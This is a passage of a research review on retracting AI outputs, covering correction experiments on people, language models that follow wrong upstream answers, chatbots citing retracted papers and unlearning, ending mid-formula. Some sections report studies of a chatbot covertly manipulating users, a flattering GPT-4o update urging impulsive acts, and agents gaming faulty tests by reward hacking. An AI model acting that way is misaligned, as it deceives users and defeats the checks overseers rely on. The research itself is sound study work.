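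On average, people's ratings moved only about half as far as this rule prescribes (a slope of 0.494, where 1 would be a perfect match). This low average comes mostly from the 67.3 percent of ratings that did not change at all after feedback. The ratings that did change moved almost as far as they should have, with a slope of 0.949.

Biswas and colleagues warn that people's beliefs may change even when their ratings don't. In the calculation above, a single correct answer might justify moving by only three points, and someone who thinks in round numbers would leave the slider at 70. People were more likely to change their rating when the result was further from what they had expected, which also fits this explanation. Similar caution applies to the 0.949, which leaves out everyone whose opinion moved too little to show up. If the manager rates her assistant the same before and after a retraction,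 she may have ignored the notice or become slightly more careful without reporting it.

### Learning that the assistant was manipulative

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, came closer to testing a retraction. They had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering people towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. For 238 of them, an interface called DISARM labelled the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation, starting after its third reply. On a 100-point scale, people who saw no labels moved an average of 15.3 points towards the view the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those who saw labels.

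After participants rated the advice, the researchers told everyone that the chatbot had been manipulating them and what it had been trying to achieve. Participants then rated the advice again for accuracy, balance, bias and helpfulness, and said whether they still planned to act on it. This debriefing counts as a retraction in a broad sense because it gave people reason not to use the advice, though it didn't identify which statements were false.

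Both groups thought less of the advice after the debriefing. On three of the five ratings, the drop was larger among people who hadn't seen the labels, which makes sense because they had more to learn. But they still rated the advice 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations more favourably than people who had seen them, even though both groups now knew the chatbot's goal.

This could be lingering reliance, if a late notice does not undo impressions that an early one would have prevented. However, the two groups had not received the same advice. The chatbot was instructed to back off when someone resisted, and people who saw the labels may have resisted more. They had also seen its tactics highlighted in its own replies, while the debriefing only described them in general. Showing another group the labels for the whole conversation at the end would help separate the effect of timing from that of seeing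 more evidence.

Before and after the conversation, Smith and colleagues asked participants how strongly they held the view the chatbot was promoting. They didn't ask again after the debriefing, so it is unknown whether the 15-point shift lasted once people learned about the manipulation and thought less of the advice. It may have lasted, because in the earlier experiments with ChatGPT's economics article, an inoculation lowered trust in AI without significantly reducing reliance on the article. People can also keep trusting an AI after they drop a false belief it gave them, as they seemed to when Drew corrected its own health myth.

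The manipulation also affected opinions of other AI systems. By the end of the study, both groups saw AI assistants in general as less competent and honest, and were less comfortable acting on their advice without checking it. The labels didn't prevent this loss of trust, and the belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell more among people who had seen the labels.

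## Which ways of retracting work best on people?

The sales manager's assistant could withdraw its 84 percent with one vague message:

> We have found an inaccuracy in an earlier response. We apologise for any inconvenience.

Or it could send her this:

> The finance team has checked last year's renewals against the signed contracts. On Monday I told you that 84 percent of customers renewed. That was wrong, and the correct figure is 48 percent. I had counted cancelled contracts as renewals. Your quarterly report and the plan to hire two people both use the wrong figure. I will remind you about this next week.

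The longer message names the false figure, replaces it, explains the mistake, says who checked, lists what depends on the figure and says that a reminder will follow. Researchers have tested most of these features one or two at a time. They used news stories and headlines instead of withdrawn AI answers, so their results apply to the assistant only by analogy.

### What retractions achieve on average

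A 2018 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy combined 65 studies and found that corrections reduced belief in misinformation by about 0.75 standard deviations (a correlation of 0.35). *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) measured how much influence misinformation still had after a correction. Across 32 studies with 6,527 participants, the remaining influence was about 0.10 standard deviations (a correlation of 0.05), which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

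The two results are compatible because a correction can greatly reduce the influence of a retracted claim without eliminating it. The remaining influence is tiny compared with the 1.52 standard deviations in Johnson and Seifert's warehouse-fire experiment. But an average this small can include studies where much of the influence remained and others where none did, so it is of little use for predicting the effect of any particular notice.

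Researchers also disagree about whether corrections work on average for claims about science. Chan and Albarracín concluded in a 2023 meta-analysis that they did not, and Butler and colleagues argued in a critique that they do. In *Reply to*, their response, Chan and Albarracín (2025) say that they had pooled several kinds of research, including studies of debunking, belief updating and continued influence. These kinds of studies compare different things, so a single average is hard to interpret.

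Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent and fitted the audience's worldview, and worse when the misinformation came from a credible source or people had encountered it several times. However, studies that differ in one of these respects usually differ in others too, so experiments that change only the retraction notice are better evidence of what makes a retraction work.

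### Naming the error and replacing it

Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, tested two features of the assistant's longer message together. They had 248 students read about a minibus accident in a series of short posts. An early post said that the passengers were elderly. Four groups later read a retraction. The retractions differed in whether they named the false detail or referred to it only vaguely, and in whether they said who the passengers really were (schoolchildren returning from a field trip). A fifth group read the false detail with no retraction, and a control group never saw it. A second experiment used the same design with a story about a burglary in which thieves had supposedly taken a minivan.

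Students then answered six open questions, and raters counted the answers that relied on the false detail. The table gives approximate residual shares, calculated from the published averages and differences.

| Retraction | Minibus story | Burglary story |
|---|---|---|
| Names the false detail and replaces it | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Replaces it without naming it | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Names it without replacing it | 0.3 | 0.4 |
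| Does neither | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The vague retraction with no replacement didn't help. The 1.3 doesn't show that it backfired, because the difference from the group with no retraction could be due to chance. When students had to say whether the minibus passengers were young, middle-aged or elderly, 96 percent of the group that read this retraction chose "elderly", almost the same as in the group that read no retraction. Nobody had told them that the age was wrong, so their answers don't show a failure of memory or reasoning. The assistant's apology for "an inaccuracy" likewise wouldn't tell the manager what was wrong.

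Naming the error is not always enough either. Of the students who read that the passengers were not elderly but got no replacement information, 38 percent still chose "elderly". Among students who got a replacement, 5 to 7 percent did. This fits the model-updating account, since a replacement fills the gap that a retraction leaves in the story.

The two stories gave different results on whether a replacement works without naming the error. Kan and colleagues think this is because the word "schoolchildren" makes it obvious that "elderly" was wrong, while the burglary notice left more room for doubt. If a message says only "the renewal rate was 48 percent," the manager might similarly think it refers to a different year or product, and keep both numbers.

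They also conclude that naming and replacing the detail eliminated its influence in the burglary story but not in the minibus story, although a larger share of the influence remained in the burglary story. They tested whether the remaining difference fell within a range that counts as negligible, so the result depends on that range and on how much individual scores vary, as well as on the size of the difference. Johnson and Seifert also found that a replacement eliminated the influence of a false claim, but most later experiments have found that some of it remains.

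### Explaining how the mistake happened

People might find a retraction more convincing if they know why the error occurred. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* tested this with 365 Americans who read about the warehouse fire. Some read only that the closet had held no paint or gas. Others also read that the person who reported the paint and gas had made an honest mistake, or had lied.

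People who read no retraction mentioned the paint and gas 2.9 times as often as those who read the bare retraction, 3.3 times as often as those told the error was an honest mistake, and 2.8 times as often as those told it was a lie. The three retractions did not differ reliably, but explanations may still help. Within the margin of error, the honest-mistake version could have cut mentions by up to 44 percent compared with the bare retraction, or raised them by about a third.

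A second experiment, with 158 people, added a story about a van crash supposedly caused by a drunk driver. Explaining the retraction again made no reliable difference, but results differed greatly between the two stories. Among people who read a retraction without an explanation, 22 percent remembered it but still blamed drink at least once in the crash story, while 65 percent remembered it but still blamed the retracted cause in the fire story. One reason may be that the fire story now listed flammable substances among the usual causes of industrial fires, which could have kept people thinking of them.

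Discrediting the source did work in an experiment cited by Spearing and colleagues, where people relied less on what a source had said after its conflict of interest or poor record was pointed out. The results may differ because of what the explanation lets people infer. Once people have been told that the closet was empty, learning that someone lied about it adds little.

By contrast, "I had counted cancelled contracts as renewals" gives the manager a reason to think that 84 percent was too high and to check the figures for earlier years. The warehouse experiments didn't test this kind of explanation. It seems worth including because it may help her catch errors in the earlier figures, even if it doesn't weaken her belief in the 84 percent.

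### Repeating the false claim in the notice

A notice that repeats "84 percent" could make the figure more familiar, and people tend to believe familiar statements. But in the eye-tracking experiment by Wong and colleagues, reminding people of the error slightly reduced their reliance on it, at least within a single session.

Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, followed people for longer. Participants rated the accuracy of real headlines from fact-checking websites on a scale from 1 to 4. One false headline, for example, said that the price of gasoline had risen 25 percent in the first half of 2018, when the true figure was 15 percent. Participants then saw one of three corrections for each false headline, except for some that the researchers left uncorrected:

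- the false detail, labelled as false
- the true detail, labelled as true
- the false detail followed by the true one, both labelled

They rated the headlines again straight away. One group of 351 people then came back after a week, and a separate group of 369 after a month.

Immediately after the corrections, people believed the false headlines least when the correction labelled the false detail as false, whether or not it then gave the true detail. Corrections that gave only the true detail left belief at least 0.4 standard deviations higher, so repeating the false claim did not strengthen belief in it.

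The true detail made a difference a week later, when people who had seen both details believed the headline about 0.2 standard deviations less than those who had seen only the false one. After a month, labelling only the false detail worked no better than showing only the true detail, and showing both still worked better than either alone, by at least 0.2 standard deviations. People who had seen both were also more likely to remember confidently that a headline had been corrected.

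Part of this advantage may come from reading time, because participants saw each detail for eight seconds and so spent twice as long on the correction with both details. Wahlheim and colleagues used this timing because people in a pilot study got bored when a single detail stayed on the screen for 16 seconds. The test was also easy for corrections to pass, because participants judged the same headline they had seen corrected. Someone who knows that gasoline rose 15 percent may still think of 2018 overall as a year of soaring prices.

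The worry about familiarity has some support. When people failed to recognise that a headline had been corrected, they sometimes believed it more than they had at the start. This happened only when the correction showed just one of the two details. Forgetting the correction may not have caused the increase, since a headline that strikes someone as plausible may be both easier to believe and harder to remember as false. After a month, people still believed corrected headlines less on average than uncorrected ones, whichever kind of correction they had seen.

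### Repetition and delay

Corrections become less effective over time. Belief in the false headlines rose between the immediate test and the later one, whichever correction people had seen. Confirmations of true headlines also faded. When a notice confirmed that a headline was true, belief in it rose by more than a standard deviation, then fell by at least 0.38 of that by the later test. People seem to forget what they learned about a headline, whether it was a correction or a confirmation. The manager may therefore need the reminder the following week even if she completely accepted the first message.

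Repeating a retraction also helps when people have seen the error several times. In *Correcting false information in memory*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2011) varied how strongly people learned a false claim and its retraction. They used repetition to strengthen learning and a distracting second task to weaken it. Stronger retractions reduced the influence of well-learned claims, but even a strong retraction did not eliminate the influence of a weakly learned one. If the manager has seen a wrong figure in a chat, a report and a budget, one notice may not be enough, and even a dozen would probably not remove its influence completely.

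The evidence on how quickly to send a retraction is mixed. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well after a delay, but Hameleers and Marquart's false fact-checks did as much damage after three days as immediately.

Retracting quickly gives people less time to act on the output, a more obvious benefit that these experiments don't measure. If the assistant withdraws its figure within an hour, the manager may not yet have put it in her report, and nobody will have advertised two jobs.

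Researchers also disagree about whether to warn people before they see false content or correct it afterward. In Walter and Murphy's meta-analysis, corrections had a larger effect than advance warnings (correlations of 0.38 and 0.16). Spearing and colleagues reviewed more recent work and judged the two about equally effective. In their own experiment, combining them worked best. Either way, an assistant can give only a general warning before its error is detected.

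### Who the notice comes from

The longer message opens with the finance team because, in the experiment by Hey and colleagues, a retractor's credibility helped only if readers knew about it in advance. Saying at the end who had checked the figure might be too late.

In two earlier experiments by the same group, the credibility of the person making a claim and the credibility of the person retracting it had effects of similar strength, and neither changed the other's effect. This implies that the more the manager trusted the assistant on Monday, the more credible its retraction has to be on Tuesday. An assistant that corrects itself may meet this requirement automatically, because someone who trusts it enough to believe its figure has some reason to believe its retraction. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, but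 in Sen and Lee's study, a chatbot that corrected itself changed beliefs no more than a webpage did.

However, appealing to a source's credibility works less well than offering a coherent alternative account. Walter and Murphy found a correlation of 0.14 for corrections that did the former, compared with 0.55 for those that did the latter. If the message had room for only one, the correct figure would be a better choice than an appeal to credibility.

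The message's list of things that depend on the 84 percent has the least direct support. It rests on the finding by Gonçalves and colleagues that people struggle to work out what they would believe without a retracted piece of evidence. Pointing to the report and the hiring plan does part of this reasoning for the manager, but the ball experiment didn't test whether such help makes a difference.

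### Reaching the people who saw the error

Participants in these experiments always received the retraction. Outside the laboratory, many people who saw an error never hear that anyone withdrew it. If they are all equally influenced to begin with, the share of the total influence that a notice removes is

share removed = reach × (1 − residual share)

where reach is the proportion of them who receive the notice. Suppose that 1,000 people saw a wrong answer. An excellent notice with a residual share of 0.2 that reaches 250 of them removes 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 percent of the influence. A mediocre one with a residual share of 0.6 that reaches everyone removes 40 percent.

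Companies that have withdrawn AI output have mostly changed the product without contacting the people who had used it. In December 2024 the BBC complained that an Apple AI summary of phone notifications had falsely reported, under the BBC's name, that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. In January 2025 Apple switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its phone software, and the release notes called them temporarily unavailable. This prevented new errors, but people who had already read the headline weren't told it was false. They were more likely to find out from the BBC's coverage.

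OpenAI said more about what had gone wrong. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users excessively, and three days later it began to reverse the update. In public posts, the company acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The posts described a general pattern and didn't withdraw particular answers. To learn from them that its advice was suspect, a user whom ChatGPT had encouraged that weekend to quit a job would have had to find a post and recognise their own conversation in it. In this respect the posts resembled the vague retractions in the minibus experiment, from which readers learned that something was wrong but not what.

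Google's case was closer to pure deletion. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, gave misleading normal ranges for liver blood tests. Google then stopped showing the summaries for some of those searches and told the newspaper that it didn't comment on individual removals. Someone who had been reassured by comparing their test results with a summary wouldn't learn from its removal that it was misleading. A notice could have mattered most in this case, because a person with liver disease might put off seeing a doctor.

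Reaching people is harder for some products than for others. A chatbot company that stores conversations could in principle attach a notice to any faulty answer it can identify. A search engine may have no way to contact someone who looked up a blood test without signing in.

### When the notice reveals what it withdraws

Naming the withdrawn item helps people who have already seen it, but it can reveal the item to people who haven't. *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) studied this problem in documents that AI models draft for someone else to read. In one real conversation, a user asked an assistant to remove a password from some code before sharing it. The assistant removed the password but added a comment saying which password it had removed, so anyone who received the code could still read the password.

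Zhang and colleagues call such a remark a revision trace. They searched public collections of chatbot conversations and found 26,753 in which a user had asked for a change. The model's reply contained a trace in 8.8 percent of them. In the largest collection, the rate was 36.8 percent when the user asked the model to remove something and 5.4 percent when the user asked it to replace something.

The researchers tested how much the traces reveal by giving six recent models 100 writing tasks, such as drafting a message to a colleague or a summary for outside readers. After the user withdrew an item, about half of the replies mentioned the edit. A reader who saw only the reply could work out what the item was in about 13 percent of cases. The rate was 18.7 percent for personal information and zero for passwords and other security credentials.

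The traces caused most of these disclosures. Readers recovered the withdrawn item from 303 of the 1,239 replies that contained a trace. After the researchers deleted the sentence with the trace, readers recovered the item from 24. When the researchers instead deleted an unrelated sentence of similar length, the number barely changed, to 293.

In a comparison on matched tasks, models mentioned the omission in 64.6 percent of replies when the user withdrew an item partway through, and in 35.6 percent when the user had said from the start to leave it out. Models warned that their entire reply would go to the recipient still left traces in 36.4 percent of replies.

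The study applies to AI retractions only by analogy, because these users were withdrawing private or unwanted material from a draft, not retracting a false claim that others had relied on. But a retraction notice can reach both people who saw the original and people who didn't. If the assistant had mistakenly put a colleague's medical details in the manager's report, a correction that repeated them would help those who had read the first version but expose the details to anyone who hadn't.

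People who saw the error need a notice that names it, while new readers need only a clean document, so the two groups can get different messages. Models already keep the two partly separate, since most traces appeared in remarks before or after the requested text. Traces appeared in the text itself 4.6 percent of the time when the model answered in a chat and 13.8 percent when it worked as an agent with files. Sending only that text therefore removes most of the traces. Zhang and colleagues also built a filter that deletes them from a finished reply with little loss of the content the recipient needs.

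## Do language models stop using a claim once it has been corrected?

The sales manager's 84 percent also reached the budget system, which is a language model. A correction can reach such a model in its current conversation, in a document it retrieves, or in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to store what the model learns. In a conversation, the model can read the error and the correction together. A retrieved document may contain the error without the correction. A claim in the weights isn't written out anywhere, so nobody can simply delete it.

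Most of the relevant experiments give a model wrong, outdated or rejected information rather than an answer that another AI system has withdrawn, so they apply to the budget system by close analogy.

### How a wrong answer from one model sways another

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct answer after reading another model's wrong one. An upstream model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 2024, drafted answers to questions from five standard test sets. Five downstream models, including newer ones such as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6, answered the same questions with and without the draft. They had the evidence they needed, such as a passage of text or a description of a database.

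The downstream models could reliably answer 2,667 questions without the draft. When they saw the draft, they got 297 of these wrong, or 11.1 percent. The highest error rate for any combination of model and test set was 32 percent. The researchers checked 82 of the errors, and in 77 of them (94 percent) the downstream model had given the same wrong answer as the draft.

The 11.1 percent understates the effect of a wrong draft, because the draft was right on many of the 2,667 questions. GPT-4o mini's drafts were wrong on about 40 percent of all the questions. If the error rate was the same on these 2,667, a wrong draft overturned a correct answer about a quarter of the time.

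Several remedies failed. On the test set large enough to show an effect, neither calling the draft "unverified tool output" instead of a teammate's answer nor telling the model to put the evidence first made a difference. Having the downstream model answer before it saw the draft didn't help either. Two annotators read 60 of the models' written explanations and agreed that the models had cited relevant evidence but followed the draft anyway.

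Notices worked better when they were specific. A general warning about the draft helped a little, and a notice that correctly located the error helped most. A notice that pointed to the wrong place didn't help. People showed a similar pattern in the minibus experiment, where the vaguest retraction had no effect. But Gong and colleagues knew the right answers when they wrote their notices, and an assistant that only suspects an error wouldn't know them.

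Removing the draft also has a cost, because most drafts help a model that would otherwise be wrong. Suppose that removing a wrong draft raises accuracy by g points, removing a right one lowers it by l points, and a share p of the removed drafts are wrong. Removal helps overall only if

p × g > (1 − p) × l, or p > l / (g + l)

On the database questions, g was 10.9 and l was about 21, so at least 66 percent of the removed drafts would have to be wrong for removal to help. On one set of reading questions, g was 1.7 and l was about 25, which raises the threshold to 94 percent. The 94 percent figure is rough because it rests on 16 wrong drafts. Still, a system that withdraws every doubtful answer could easily make the next model less accurate.

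### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested whether a model accepts a correct answer from others as readily as a wrong one. They gave 2,500 multiple-choice questions to four small open models from 2023 and 2024. Each model answered once, saw short replies from six simulated colleagues, and answered again. The researchers defined two rates:

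- harmful revision: the share of initially right answers that became wrong
- beneficial revision: the share of initially wrong answers that became right

In the baseline condition, three colleagues gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave the same wrong answer or all six gave the right one.

| Model | Harmful revision, baseline → all wrong | Beneficial revision, baseline → all right |
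|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% → 62.9% | 32.7% → 51.5% |

Overall, colleagues who were unanimously wrong raised harmful revision by 47 points, while colleagues who were unanimously right raised beneficial revision by only 19. Qu et al. conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

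The baseline exaggerates this difference. It already gave the right answer three votes and each wrong answer at most one, so models had less room to improve than to get worse. Qwen2.5 adopted the unanimous answer almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, yet measured against this baseline it looks far easier to mislead than to correct. Mistral's beneficial revision rose more than its harmful revision. In the unanimous conditions alone, the models abandoned 63 percent of their right answers and fixed 52 percent of their wrong ones. Qu and colleagues point out that even this gap may arise because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be harder.

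The models kept about half of their wrong answers even when six colleagues unanimously gave the right one. The colleagues gave no reasons for their answers, and doing so might have helped. When all the colleagues were wrong, models asked to reason step by step were less likely to abandon a right answer. Asking models to reflect before settling on an answer mostly made them less likely to change it at all.

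### Corrections within a conversation

Unlike the models in those experiments, a model given an explicit correction doesn't have to decide whom to follow, but the old claim can still affect what it writes. Ding tested 200 short corrections like the one that moved a meeting from Thursday to Monday. In eight of nine open models, the old value influenced the next prediction more than it did in a control version, where the same value belonged to something else. It multiplied the odds of the old value against the new one by about 1.8 to 10, depending on the model. If the odds favoured Monday by 1,000 to 1, a tenfold shift would still leave Monday favoured by 100 to 1, but in a closer case it could change the answer.

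This happens partly because a model computes its internal representation of each word from that word and the ones before it, and doesn't revise the representation when more text arrives. Its representation of "Thursday" is therefore already fixed when it reaches the correction. In three of the models, the answer drew directly on the original statement, and blocking access to that statement at least halved the old value's influence. In the other six, the old value also reached the answer through later text, including the correction itself. Ding concludes that adding a correction works less well than removing the corrected text.

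Information that a user has replaced can also affect a model's actions several turns later. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight models in conversations where a user changes a detail of a request, such as a restaurant's price range. They hid the first mention of either the old or the new value from the model and measured how far its preference shifted. Right after the change, the new mention had more influence. Four turns later, four models relied about equally on the two mentions, and the other four relied more on the old one. This comparison leaves out later repetitions of either value, so it doesn't show that the models were choosing the old value.

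A separate test measured which value models chose in pairs of conversations that differed only in a final cue about which value was valid. Qwen 7B chose correctly in both conversations for 3 percent of the pairs, and Llama 70B did so for 72 percent. Larger models therefore seem much better at working out which value applies, even though the old one is still available to them.

A model may have more to undo after a correction when it has to produce a long piece of work. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 models from 2025 ambiguous writing, planning and coding requests, and clarified what the user wanted either before or after the request. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 50.0 percent of the time when the clarification came first and 42.8 percent when the ambiguous request came first. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 55.4 and 45.7 percent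 of the time, respectively.

Traces of the abandoned interpretation were most common in code, with a score of 0.256, compared with 0.141 for plans and 0.125 for writing. Lin and colleagues think early assumptions become part of a program's structure, which makes them harder to remove than a phrase in a memo. The traces decreased after an explicit rollback to the state before the wrong assumption. One limitation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the results. The traces also didn't consistently increase when the clarification came late, so something else may explain part of the drop in success.

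Indirect corrections are difficult even for some newer models. If someone says that some guests left early, listeners usually infer that others stayed. The speaker can cancel that inference by adding that everyone left. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 kept its belief in 96 percent of natural examples where it should have, but updated correctly in only 32 percent of those where a later remark cancelled the inference. On the same kind of examples, the best model's overall accuracy was 40 percent, and people's was 72 percent. The assistant's explicit message about the 84 percent should be easier for the budget system to use, but the system would still have to infer that customers may not be loyal.

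### When a false claim returns in new articles

A model may also encounter a false claim in documents written by other models. Liu simulated this with four recent models: Kimi K2.6 and the "Flash" versions of Qwen3.8, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1. For each of 12 facts, such as where NASA held a briefing, each model received true and false accounts and wrote short news articles for a general audience. The false accounts outnumbered the true ones by three to one, with no indication of which were correct.

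Each simulated community had two writers and ran for five rounds. From the third round on, each writer in one version received the two articles from the previous round. In the other version, each writer received outside material of the same length instead. The rest of the writers' input was the same in both versions, so the comparison isolates the effect of returning the articles.

| Articles in the final round, out of 96 | Outside material | Returned articles |
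|---|---|---|
| Contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Endorse the false claim | 22 | 14 |
| Explicitly reject the false claim | 15 | 18 |
| Adopt the correct account | 25 | 22 |

Feeding the articles back as input made the false claim slightly more common, although fewer articles endorsed it. The NASA briefing, for example, took place in Washington, but the false accounts put it in Houston. When articles were fed back, all eight final articles mentioned Houston without endorsing or rejecting it. A writer can report that most posts place the event in Houston without taking a position, and the next writer may then repeat the city's name.

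The increase was small, and Kimi K2.6 accounted for six of the seven additional articles containing a false claim. DeepSeek endorsed false claims more often when its articles returned. With outside material, 85 of the 96 articles already contained the claim, so the number could not have risen much.

Liu also tested whether removing the false detail from returned articles would stop it from spreading. One edit changed "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location". Across the 12 facts, 35 of 48 new articles contained a false claim without rejecting it before such edits, and 36 of 48 did afterwards. A second run gave 36 in both conditions. The edits had little chance of working because the writers' other sources still contained the false details. Similarly, correcting the manager's quarterly report would not help much if the budget system also retrieved three memos that quote it.

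### Rejected work that other agents still copy

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on cheating in teams of AI agents. The experiments used shared files that contained both a piece of work and a notice rejecting it. The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests for each program was faulty, so correct code always failed it. An agent could submit honest code that failed, report the faulty test, or, against its instructions, cheat by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test expected.

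Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

In the experiment closest to a retraction, the record marked a cheat as accepted and then added that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. This reduced cheating from 96 to 68 percent. The residual share depends on how many agents would have cheated without seeing the cheat, which other experiments in the series measured. When agents knew that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 44 percent cheated without an example. Without that information, about 6 percent did. The two baselines give residual shares of

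(0.68 − 0.44) / (0.96 − 0.44), or about 0.46

(0.68 − 0.06) / (0.96 − 0.06), or about 0.69

By either calculation, a large part of the cheat's influence remained after the reversal. Both estimates are rough because the baselines come from separate experiments.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats with the reviewer's verdicts, and 59 of 172 (34 percent) cheated. Vaid takes this as evidence that rejection offers little protection. But the experiment had no group that saw an empty record under the same reviewer. The cheating rate without an example ranged from almost zero to 44 percent depending on the instructions, so it is unclear how many of the 59 were copying.

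Rejecting a cheat also differs from retracting a false claim, because other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test, while the 84 percent is useless once the manager knows it is wrong. Labeling a cheat "accepted" also signals that the team permits cheating, and reversing the label removes only that signal. Both the method and the permission seem to matter, since agents copied identical code much more often when the record marked it as accepted.

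Warnings from honest agents worked well when the record did not label the cheat as accepted. After a teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did when it was labelled as accepted. A second warning reduced cheating further in a test with one unlabelled cheat, where 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

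In larger networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. None of the code carried an acceptance label. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings.

Starting a new conversation also limited the spread of cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and stayed in the same conversation cheated on a second problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Vaid didn't test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would have a similar effect.

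The results also varied by model, and not every model copied an accepted cheat it could see. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where such a cheat was visible.

### Retracted papers in chatbots' answers

Researchers can use scientific papers to test models against a known answer, because journals publish retraction notices. A model may have learned a paper's claims in training without learning about the retraction, or may have learned both without connecting them.

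Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, to assess the quality of 217 prominent papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns. They requested 30 reports on each paper. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and the model gave 190 relatively high scores. The researchers didn't ask directly about retractions, so the results don't show whether the model would have recognised one if they had.

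Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open models from 2025 without internet access. He gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent papers and asked whether each had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 29 as retracted, Gemma 3 27B identified 25, and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19. The models missed 82 to 88 percent of the retractions, and their explanations for the ones they identified were often wrong.

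The models weren't simply guessing. On titles and abstracts of papers that no journal had retracted, they raised 28 false alarms in about 48,800 usable answers, or 0.06 percent, and they tended to recognise the same retracted papers. But retractions are so rare that even a few false alarms matter. If journals had retracted one paper in 1,000, and the models recognised 15 percent of those, their average in the test, only about one in five papers they called retracted would really be retracted. This is a practical problem because, as Thelwall told Retraction Watch, a conscientious author might well ask a model to check a list of references.

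Many of the models' replies said only that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that the models were checking the supplied text instead of what they had learned. The comparison set accidentally included three papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". When the models received the full texts, they correctly identified these papers as retracted in eight of nine cases. Nine cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast suggests that models use a retraction notice much more readily when it is in the document than when they have to remember it.

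Search could therefore help a great deal if it returns the retraction notice along with the paper, but it could also return an old copy without the notice. None of these experiments tested a current system that searches the web, so we can't tell from them how often such systems detect retractions. Earlier chatbots often failed to warn their users. beSpacific reposted a news report about a test in which GPT-4o answered questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. GPT-4o cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three.

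*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a larger test by Yao and co-authors (2025), in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers. The result doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter a retracted paper, because it is a share of the papers, not of the answers.

Chauhan proposes a score for AI systems that write about science:

retraction-aware score = 1 − (retracted citations used without a warning) / max(1, citations that support a claim)

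The maximum prevents division by zero when an answer has no supporting citations. An answer with 20 supporting citations, two of which cite retracted papers without a warning, scores 1 − 2/20, or 0.90. Mentioning a retracted paper to explain its retraction doesn't lower the score.

The score is easy to calculate from public databases, but it can be high even when an answer is unreliable. Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the medical literature may often score about 0.998, because few papers are retracted. The score also weights every citation equally. An answer that bases its main recommendation on one retracted trial and cites 49 sound papers for background scores 0.98. If the system repeats the trial's result without citing anything, it scores 1.

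### Removing a claim from a trained model

If a model learned a false claim in training, a correction in one conversation won't carry over to the next. Developers can try unlearning, further training meant to remove specific knowledge from the model. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested this on claims that two small open models, OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3 8B, had probably seen in training. One of its datasets contained 141 claims from 91 retracted papers.

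Researchers wrote several questions about each claim, divided them into two sets, and trained a model to forget the answers in one set. If the model also forgot the answers in the other set, it had lost the claim. If it forgot only the answers it was trained to forget, it had only learned not to give those answers to those questions.

One method, gradient difference, adjusts the weights to minimise

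average log p(answer) on questions to forget − λ × average log p(answer) on questions to keep

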